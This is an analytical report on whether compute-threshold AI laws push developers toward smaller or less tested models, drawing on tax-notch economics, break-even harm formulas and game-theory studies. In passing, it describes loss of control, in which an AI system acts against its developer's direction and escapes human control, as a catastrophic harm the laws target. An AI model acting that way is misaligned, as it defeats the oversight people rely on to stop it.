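# Does AI regulation raise risk by pushing organisations toward smaller, less reliable or less tested models?

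## The claim, and the rules it concerns

Many laws on advanced AI impose duties only above a threshold, usually a certain amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union set one in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since adopted one ten times higher. Legislators favour this design because it covers a few very large models and exempts most of the industry. Critics argue that thresholds could add to the risk the laws are meant to reduce. To escape the duties, a developer may build a smaller model, test it less or understate what it can do, and a business may settle for a worse model if the regulated ones are more expensive or harder to obtain.

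The dispute goes back at least to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models of their day) that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It returned in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill with a comparatively low threshold. Critics have often combined several complaints, some of which have little to do with anyone switching models.

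### What the line measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the European threshold of 10^25. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American states' threshold of 10^26.

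FLOP here means a number of operations, although engineers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second. SB 1047 used both quantities, as its text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows. The bill defined a "computing cluster" by speed, at 10^20 operations per second or more. A cluster running at a theoretical limit of 10^20 operations per second would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

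Training compute differs from inference compute, which a finished model uses each time it answers. Training compute can also be a poor measure of how much a model depends on earlier work. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it part of the larger model's ability with relatively little compute. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning produced by a DeepSeek model. They roughly estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind the model cost close to $1 billion. DeepSeek could build on Llama because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

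A smaller model is not necessarily less reliable. Capability is what a model can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly and within its instructions. A modest model that only sorts invoices may have low capability but very high reliability, while a frontier agent may finish a week of programming in one run and delete the wrong files in the next. The amount of testing is a separate matter, since an untested model may be sound but nobody can know whether it is. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, told OpenAI and Anthropic that it was good business to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability". He evidently thinks developers can gain reliability by giving up capability. If he is right, a rule that pushed developers toward weaker models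 would not necessarily push them toward less reliable ones.

### The claim in four links

Set out in full, the claim has four links:

1. A rule imposes a cost on models above a line.
2. An organisation changes the model it builds or uses, so as to stay below the line.
3. The replacement is less reliable or less tested than the model it displaced, or its developer misdescribes it.
4. Total harm ends up higher than it would have been with no rule.

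A covered model is one that a rule applies to. A substitution effect is a change in which model an organisation builds or uses, caused by the rule. The cause matters because developers also make small models simply because they cost less to run. Avoidance means lawfully changing a product or its classification so that the rule does not apply, such as stopping training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the rule's threshold is 10^26. Evasion means breaking the rule, such as by training past the threshold and reporting a false figure. If many developers practised avoidance, we would expect bunching, an unusually large number of models just on the unregulated side of the threshold.

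Even if the rest of the chain holds, whether total harm rises depends on three quantities. The switching share, *s*, is the share of use that the rule moves from covered to uncovered models. The relative harm, *m*, is the expected harm per use of the substitute, divided by that of the covered model without the rule. The rule's benefit, *r*, is the fraction by which the rule cuts expected harm per use of the models that stay covered.

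Suppose, with invented numbers and total use held constant, that a rule makes the use it still covers 20 percent safer but a tenth of use switches to a substitute that is twice as harmful. The remaining use then produces 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original harm and the switched use produces 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, for a total of 0.92. Harm falls by 8 percent even though some use has moved to a worse model. If 30 percent of use switches instead, the total is 0.56 + 0.60 = 1.16, so harm rises and the critics are right. A true story about one developer that shrank a model to avoid a law would therefore settle very little, because it wouldn't establish how much use switched, how much more harmful the substitute was, or how much safer the rule made the remaining use.

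The result also depends on which kind of harm is counted. Everyday failures, such as a wrong figure in a report or a security hole in generated code, are common and mostly small. Catastrophic harm would come from deliberate misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's or user's direction and nobody can stop it. A weaker substitute may well make more everyday mistakes but be less able to help a terrorist, so *m* would be above one for everyday harm and below one for catastrophic harm. This is only a tendency, because a weaker model without safeguards could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses to help.

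The legislation in question is meant to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, or harm of comparable gravity. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the Illinois statute covers death or injury to more than 50 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or escape from human control. Such a statute could achieve its aim even if ordinary errors increased, so counting only those errors could make it look like a failure.

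### The triggers now on the books

The 10^26 figure entered American policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded. The three state laws that use it have similar structures, with some duties for every frontier developer and heavier ones for a "large" developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the European AI Act, a model above 10^25 is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start of New York's law. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) is the fullest critical account of the federal executive order. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New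 Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) is the source for the penalty and dates in California's law.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Penalties | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | AI Act, Articles 51, 55, 101 and 113 |
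| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower channels; large developers also publish a safety framework and send in risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Similar reports, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection | Public enforcement, no private suits | Enacted December 2025; in force January 1, 2027 | Mondaq; WXXI News |
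| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Civil penalties, which the attorney general may seek | Signed July 6, 2026; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Mondaq |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark; the NSA director decides | Voluntary: up to 30 days' government access before release | None in the order | Signed June 2026 | De Mooy; Mondaq |

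The consequences of crossing the threshold differ a great deal from row to row. California's maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which its heavier tier begins, and most of its duties involve writing, publishing and reporting. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue has little reason to make its main product much worse to avoid these. A European fine can be far larger. A thirty-day delay before release could also cost a leading developer more than any Californian penalty, but a developer cannot easily aim to stay below a benchmark that is classified. De Mooy criticises the executive order on this point, arguing that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review.

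These triggers put duties on developers, so an organisation that buys access to a model would be affected indirectly, through prices, delays or withdrawn products. De Mooy describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, and customers found that the government could cut off a critical supplier without warning. A compute threshold did not cause that shutdown, but the case suggests why a hospital or bank might keep a second-best model in reserve.

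### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the federal frontier bills by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, has gone furthest in drafting. Its threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised outline in November that would let stronger state laws stand, but that the full text had not appeared by November 29. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte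 had not signed on to the changes.

Other bills would have much heavier consequences for the developers they cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, as a licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has two financial thresholds: a training cost above $100 million and, for an operator that offers the system to others, at least $500 million of revenue from it in the prior year. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20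 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Anthropic's draft stands apart because of its lower compute threshold, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) gives as 10^25 FLOP. The company confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the text, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed a near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion.

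How many firms that line would cover depends on the bill's other tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft is based on Anthropic's June policy framework, which covered a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. If the bill included those tests, a startup that crossed 10^25 but met neither test would not be covered. On November 5, the law firm still called the document an early, private draft. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company will revise the clause that overrides state law.

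Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, while Trump remains president. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another essay on November 30 with five principles for such legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

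### Who makes the claim, and in what form

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely, and yearly outside audits. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He asked whether regulators should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks" regardless of cost and computation.

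Newsom was describing a gap in coverage. In his account, dangerous small models that the law doesn't cover exist anyway, and nobody needs to change models because of the law. The gap alone doesn't change the amount of harm outside the law. False security makes matters worse only if someone relaxes because of it, such as a company that skips its own checks on an uncovered model or a legislature that thinks its job is done. Total harm could then rise, but through complacency rather than through organisations switching models.

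In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data and methods let smaller models overtake larger ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute. If so, a fixed compute threshold would do a poor job of separating riskier models from safer ones, which is a reason to expect only a modest benefit from the rule. Her argument also suggests that the rule is easier to avoid, since a developer who can reach the same capability with less compute loses little by staying under the threshold. But for the same reason, the model built to stay under it need not be worse.

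The venture capital firm a16z, for which Appenzeller and Perault write, objects that compute thresholds cover too many firms. It invests in startups and is concerned about their compliance costs. Appenzeller and Perault argue that a given amount of training becomes cheaper over time, so a threshold meant for the largest companies ends up covering small ones, and they would use revenue instead. They cite a 2023 proposal to require government approval for any model above a billion parameters, a size that most commercial models soon exceeded. That proposal measured parameters rather than compute, but the worry about fixed numbers applies to both. California's law, which followed a few months later, partly addresses their objection by exempting small companies above 10^26 operations from publishing a safety framework, though they still have reporting duties.

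Sacks has made a similar case in sharper language. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 he accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it sought rules that would hold back its competitors, and blamed it for state legislation that was "damaging the startup ecosystem". A year later he wrote that the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases his remarks of November 30, in which he compared the threshold with leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and said that rich laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than small firms.

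Sacks and a16z predict that the costs of regulation will concentrate the market, leaving customers with fewer alternatives to the big laboratories. If they are right, use would shift toward large, covered models rather than small, untested ones. Both shifts could happen if some startups closed and others kept their models below the threshold, but Appenzeller and Perault give no example of a developer that did the latter. Their complaint also conflicts with Newsom's. He thought the threshold might exclude too many dangerous models, but lowering it would aggravate their concern, since they think it already covers too many harmless companies.

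De Mooy comes closest to the second link when she writes that compute can be "structured under a threshold", meaning that developers can arrange their training to stay below it. She presents this as a weakness of the measure and cites no case of a developer doing this. She accepts compute as one screen among several, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on changes made after training.

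That is close to the position of those who defend the thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer the month after Newsom's veto, proposes that regulators use compute to pick out the models that need testing for dangerous capabilities, and restrict a model only if the tests give cause. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas the number of users or the damage done becomes known only after release. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the burden of testing falls on companies that can pay for it. Without such a filter, according to the article, a regulator would have to order expensive evaluations of thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and small companies would suffer most. On this view, contrary to a16z's argument, a threshold set far above the startups' models is their best protection.

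The article's factual premise is that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The author concedes that reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from computation while answering, may weaken that relationship, and suggests counting other kinds of compute or adding a clause for models of similar capability. The premise also concerns the first appearance of a dangerous ability. Other developers may later reproduce the ability with far less compute, and the author explicitly leaves open whether the threshold should then be lowered. That later period is when a developer could most easily avoid the rule without giving up much performance.

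## Economic models: when a threshold could raise total risk

The number of developers who would stay under a threshold depends on the cost of the duties above it and the profit a developer would lose by building a smaller model. Nobody outside the companies knows either number, but a simple economic model shows how the two combine. A short calculation then gives the share of use that would have to switch to smaller models before total harm went up.

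### Duties that begin all at once

A notch is economists' term for a sudden jump in a tax bill or legal burden. *Buenas Notches*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, gives the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, who lose their eligibility if they earn more than a set limit. A kink is a gentler change, such as a higher tax rate that applies only to income above a threshold, so that someone who earns an extra dollar still keeps part of it.

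Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, analysed Pakistan's income tax, in which crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. People earning just above a threshold could have worked less and had more to spend. In their model, everyone who would otherwise earn between the threshold and some higher income drops back to the threshold, and the person at the top of that band is indifferent between dropping back and staying put. Incomes therefore bunch at the threshold, leaving a gap above it.

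Compute thresholds are notches too. Under California's law, a developer takes on the same duties for a training run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations as for one three times that size, and none for a run of 9.9 × 10^25.

Suppose each developer has a preferred amount of training compute that maximises its profit. Using more or less reduces profit by *b* times the square of the distance from that amount, measured in factors of ten. If *b* is $100 million, using a tenth of the preferred compute reduces profit by $100 million, while using half, which is 0.3 factors of ten away, reduces it by about $9 million. Crossing the threshold costs the developer *K*, however far past it the developer goes.

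A developer whose preferred model lies a distance *d* above the threshold can build that model and pay *K*, or build one at the threshold and lose *b* × *d*². It will choose the model at the threshold if *b* × *d*² is less than *K*, that is, if *d* is less than √(*K*/*b*).

| Compliance cost *K* | √(*K*/*b*), with *b* at $100 million | Developers step back if they wanted up to | Most compute any of them gives up |
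|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.10 | 1.26 times the threshold | 21% |
| $5 million | 0.22 | 1.67 times the threshold | 40% |
| $100 million | 1.00 | 10 times the threshold | 90% |

Even a light rule should therefore produce some avoidance. A developer that wanted to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations would lose only about $45,000 by stopping at 10^26, and would save $1 million in compliance costs. But a developer that wanted 10^27 would stop at 10^26 only if compliance cost at least $100 million. A model built to avoid a light rule would also be only a small downgrade, with at least 79 percent of the compute its developer wanted. Only an expensive rule would lead a developer to build a much smaller model.

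Not everyone who would gain by staying below a threshold does so. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 percent of wage earners in the senseless range stayed there, often, it seems, because they did not understand the tax. A company planning an expensive training run will presumably read the law more closely, but it may not be able to stop exactly at the threshold. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so a careful developer would leave a margin, which makes stepping back less attractive. In Europe, stopping short doesn't guarantee an exemption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the authorities there, unlike those under the American bills, can designate smaller models. If a developer saw an even chance of designation, avoiding a $5 million duty would be worth only $2.5 million to it, and the band of developers that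 step back would end at 1.44 times the threshold instead of 1.67.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft article on general-purpose models, which the think tank chose as the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it budgets €362,500 for five extra staff to work on evaluations for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Evaluation costs rise with the size of the model, while the cost of documentation and quality management stays the same.

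| Training compute | Total compliance cost (sum of the parts) | Total investment in the model | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | about €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

These percentages are low partly because the investment figures include the full price of buying the chips, and a developer that rented them would spend less. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it estimated costs for a draft of the Act rather than the version that passed. Whether a developer drops below the threshold depends on whether complying costs more than dropping below it, not on compliance's share of investment. Even a cost of 0.07 percent can lead a developer that is 5 percent over the threshold to drop below it, because giving up that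 5 percent costs even less.

If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, €1.4 million would move developers down to the threshold if they had wanted models up to about 1.3 times that size. This still assumes *b* is $100 million, which looks low for a model that has received €2 billion of investment. If *b* were $1 billion, only developers that wanted models up to 1.09 times the threshold would move.

The estimate of *K* could easily be wrong too. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its example is a California rule on risk assessments under the state's privacy law, which officials expected to take each business 120 hours in the first year. The author asked chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence about the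 real burden, but official figures may well be too low. The amounts are small either way. At the officials' average wage of $56.40 an hour, given in the version of the analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, 580 hours would cost less than $33,000. If The Future Society's figure for the largest models were also five times too low, the true cost would be about €7 million, and the band would end at 1.8 times the threshold with *b* at $100 million.

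For a small company in California, *K* may be lower still. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the state's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The law doesn't specify how the state would enforce the lighter duties of a startup that crosses 10^26.

None of these estimates includes delay, which could cost far more than the paperwork. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would lose $100 million if a month's wait for approval reduced that month's sales by 12 percent. A licensing law such as Senator Schiff's could therefore make the hundred-million-dollar case realistic. The state laws now in force in the US probably belong near the top of the first table.

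### Is compute different because it is an expense?

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, by the policy writer Dean Ball (2024), compares compute thresholds with Dodd-Frank, the American banking law, which treats banks differently according to the capital they hold. That law also distorts behaviour, but banks generally want to grow. Compute is an expense, so developers already have a reason to use less of it when they can get the same result, and a threshold gives them another.

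Ball gives two examples from the spring of 2024. Cohere had released a model that, by his account, outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. The Japanese company Sakana AI had merged existing open models into a better one with very little computation. He concludes that regulators have two poor options. They can keep raising the threshold, but then it would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capability below it. Or they can leave the threshold where it is and end up supervising much of the industry. He would stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, and keep it at most for reporting.

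In the notch model, each developer's preferred size already reflects the ordinary price of compute. The developer has cut compute to the point where further savings would lose it more in revenue, and a bank likewise has a size beyond which growth isn't profitable. A developer's readiness to shrink its model therefore depends on how quickly profit falls below the preferred size, not on the expense of compute by itself. If better data, merging or distillation can make up for missing compute, as in Ball's examples, profit falls slowly and *b* is small. With *b* at $10 million, a compliance cost of $1 million leads developers that wanted up to 2.1 times the threshold to shrink their models to stay under it.

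When switching to a smaller model barely reduces a developer's profit, avoiding the threshold is more likely but tends to be less harmful, because customers find the smaller model nearly as good. The exception is harm that customers don't notice or don't bear themselves, such as a model's usefulness to criminals, which may hardly affect the developer's profit.

Ball's argument also makes avoidance harder to detect. If developers need less compute every year for a given capability, many models will fall below a fixed threshold regardless of the law, and only a cluster of models just below it would suggest avoidance. Efficiency can also push models above the threshold, because developers may buy more compute when each unit achieves more. Ball accepts that frontier developers aim for massive scale, and by Sacks's comparison leading models have since reached about 10^27 operations.

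The American states' revenue test is closer to the banking case, because few companies would turn away customers to stay under $500 million. But a developer escapes the heavier duties if it stays below either the revenue or the compute threshold, so a company already above the revenue threshold can still avoid them by limiting its compute.

### How much switching a rule can bear

In the earlier invented example, with *m* at 2 and *r* at 20 percent, harm fell when a tenth of use switched and rose when 30 percent did. To find the turning point, take harm without the rule as 1. The share of use that stays, 1 − *s*, causes 1 − *r* times as much harm as before, and the share that switches causes *m* times as much. Total harm with the rule is then

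(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *s* × *m*.

Multiplying out gives 1 − *r* + *s*(*m* − 1 + *r*). The total exceeds 1 only if *s*(*m* − 1 + *r*) is greater than *r*. For a substitute more harmful than the original, the rule therefore backfires if

*s* > *r* / (*m* − 1 + *r*).

| Relative harm of the substitute (*m*) | Break-even switching if *r* = 5% | If *r* = 20% | If *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never backfires | never backfires | never backfires |
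| 1.1 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 11% |

If a rule does little good, even a small amount of switching can raise total risk. Critics' doubts about the benefits of compute thresholds therefore matter here, even when the critics don't discuss avoidance. A rule that does a lot of good can also raise total risk if the substitute is very harmful. But if the substitute is no more harmful than the original would have been without the rule, switching can't make the rule raise total risk, even if everyone switches.

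The baseline for *m* is the covered model without the rule. Suppose a developer trims its model by a fifth and runs the same tests it would have run anyway. The public loses the extra safety from the additional tests the law would have required of the larger model, but it is no worse off than with no law, so *m* is about one. For *m* to be well above one, either the smaller model must be noticeably less reliable, which comparative tests of models can help to establish, or the law must lead the developer to test less than it would have done voluntarily. A developer might test less if it feared that a worrying result would lead the authorities to designate its model.

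The notch model can be used to estimate the switching share. Suppose twenty covered models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between one and ten times the threshold, and customers use them all equally. With *b* at $100 million, a compliance cost of $1 million leads developers to shrink two of them, and a cost of $5 million leads them to shrink four or five. If *r* is 20 percent, overall harm rises once the compliance cost passes about $2.8 million with *m* at 2, $8 million with *m* at 1.5, or $44 million with *m* at 1.1. The first case is strange, because the models that shrink become twice as harmful even though no developer gives up more than a third of its compute. If customers mostly use the largest models, which are the last to shrink, the switching share will be smaller.

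Even if no developer shrinks its models, customers could still switch to smaller or less tested ones. Under the lighter laws, higher prices alone are unlikely to make them switch. A company with $500 million of revenue that passed on $1.4 million of compliance costs in full would raise its prices by about 0.3 percent. Delays and withdrawn products would be a stronger reason to switch.

The formula leaves a good deal out:

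- It treats *r* and *s* as separate, although a stricter rule will probably raise both. Doubling *r* from 20 to 40 percent, with *m* at 2, lifts the break-even share from 17 to 29 percent, so the stricter rule does better only if it doesn't cause too much extra switching.
- It covers only use that the rule would otherwise have reached. If Newsom was right about false security, models that were never above the line could also become more dangerous.
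- It uses a single *m*, although everyday and catastrophic harm may each need their own.
- It holds total use constant.

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) drops the last of these assumptions. In its model, firms differ in efficiency, and each unit of output does some harm, more if the firm is exempt. The most efficient firms grow past the exemption and comply, those in the middle limit their output to the exemption level, and the least efficient stay below it. If the regulator raises the exemption, some firms shrink to fit under it. Each unit they make then does more harm, but they make fewer units, so society may gain or lose. Kaplow also finds cases where firms have too little incentive to shrink. In the AI case, a customer who moves to a model that does 1.5 times as much harm per use, but uses it half as much, causes 0.75 times the original harm.

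That offset is less dependable for AI because training compute isn't output. A model trained just under the threshold can serve as many customers as a slightly larger one, and perhaps more if it is cheaper to run. The comparison works better for the capability to do serious damage, if that capability grows with compute. Kaplow also describes a rule so costly that no firm crosses the threshold. Such a rule can still be better than no rule because it keeps harmful output down. A compute threshold with the same effect would effectively cap model size. Someone who thinks very large models are the main danger might be content with that, but someone more worried about everyday errors would not.

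### A backfire without any switching

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a rule can lower safety even if nobody switches to a different model. Their game has a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it to a particular use such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist invests in the model's performance and safety, and the specialist then adds to both. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

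The mechanism is easiest to see in the simplified version of the model, where companies can invest only in safety. In this example, revenue equals the final level of safety, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the two companies' shares of revenue are fixed at half each. With no rule, each company adds 0.25, so the product's final safety level is 0.50 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

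If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, just below the 0.50 the market already provides, the generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or give up the business. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before. By the same formulas, lower minimums reduce safety further, down to a minimum of 0.375, where the product is a quarter less safe than without the rule. Below 0.375, the product would earn too little for the generalist to gain by investing nothing, so it invests as it did without the rule.

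In the paper's version of the example, the companies foresee this when they bargain. The generalist takes about 88 percent of the revenue and adds 0.245, but safety still ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove for the simplified game that some minimum just below the unregulated level always has this effect, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A larger share for the generalist widens the range of harmful minimums.

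A stricter rule removes the problem, because with a minimum of 0.50 or more, any product the companies still choose to make must be at least as safe as before. Placing duties on both companies works better still. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies would have liked to agree on this by themselves, but they needed the law to make the agreement binding, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have gained by adding less than it promised.

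These results depend partly on the assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can observe, buyers pay more for safety, penalties ensure compliance, and the generalist has no competitor. The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of investment. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 further games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found backfiring just below the unregulated level of safety when the burden fell mainly on the specialist. They tried many rules and revenue splits, but used only one basic set of costs and revenues.

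The thresholds in this game are levels of safety, so a company cannot escape them by training a smaller model. In the break-even formula, the result corresponds to a negative *r*, meaning that the rule makes regulated use more dangerous and total risk rises even if no one switches models. The result applies to weak rules placed on specialists alone, whereas California's law and similar laws place duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. If anything, the paper counts against the view that governments should regulate only the uses of AI, not its developers.

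### Races between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competition, which Laufer and colleagues leave out. It simulates a population of developers racing toward a large prize. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that skips them risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. It also loses its income for any round in which the regulator catches it. Over time, developers imitate whoever is doing best.

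If the prize is close, speed is decisive. If careless developers are *v* times as fast as careful ones, careful behaviour is better for the group when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*, but it spreads without regulation only when the probability is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, regulation helps, because carelessness takes over even though all the developers would be better off if everyone took precautions. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without regulation. Below 33 percent, the group gains from moving fast, so enforcing precautions makes it worse off. Adding more developers to the race widens the range in which regulation is useful. If the prize is far away, there is a range in the model where developers are too cautious and less monitoring would raise welfare.

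Regulation can therefore do harm in this model by delaying or preventing the benefits of innovation, but it doesn't make accidents more common, so the model isn't evidence that safety rules increase danger. Welfare means the average payoff of the racers and leaves out the public, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as low. In an extended version, the racers share the damage, but outsiders still bear none of it.

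Later work looks for sanctions that avoid this loss. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, find that punishment can slow unsafe developers or hold back useful innovation, depending on the conditions, and that rewards don't hold back innovation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises a variant in which the regulator punishes only developers that voluntarily commit to safety and then break that commitment. This greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the range where regulation is needed, without over-regulating the low-risk range. California's law is partly similar, since IAPP lists a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework among the violations. But the law makes publishing the framework compulsory, and it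 exempts developers that stay below the 10^26 threshold.

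## Legal texts: what the rules count and what they leave out

The calculations above treated a developer's training compute as known, but the developer has to estimate it, and the laws differ on which computations count. The exclusions matter for the critics' claim because a developer that can move work outside the count may stay below a threshold without building a much weaker model.

### Estimating the total

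Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. By this method, two well-documented models from 2024 fall on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Both models are now old, and leading models use far more compute.

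| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The answer depends on using the right number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has about 671 billion but activates only a small part of them for each token. Multiplying by all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, a developer can count the operations in one pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes.

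A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the chips performed about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

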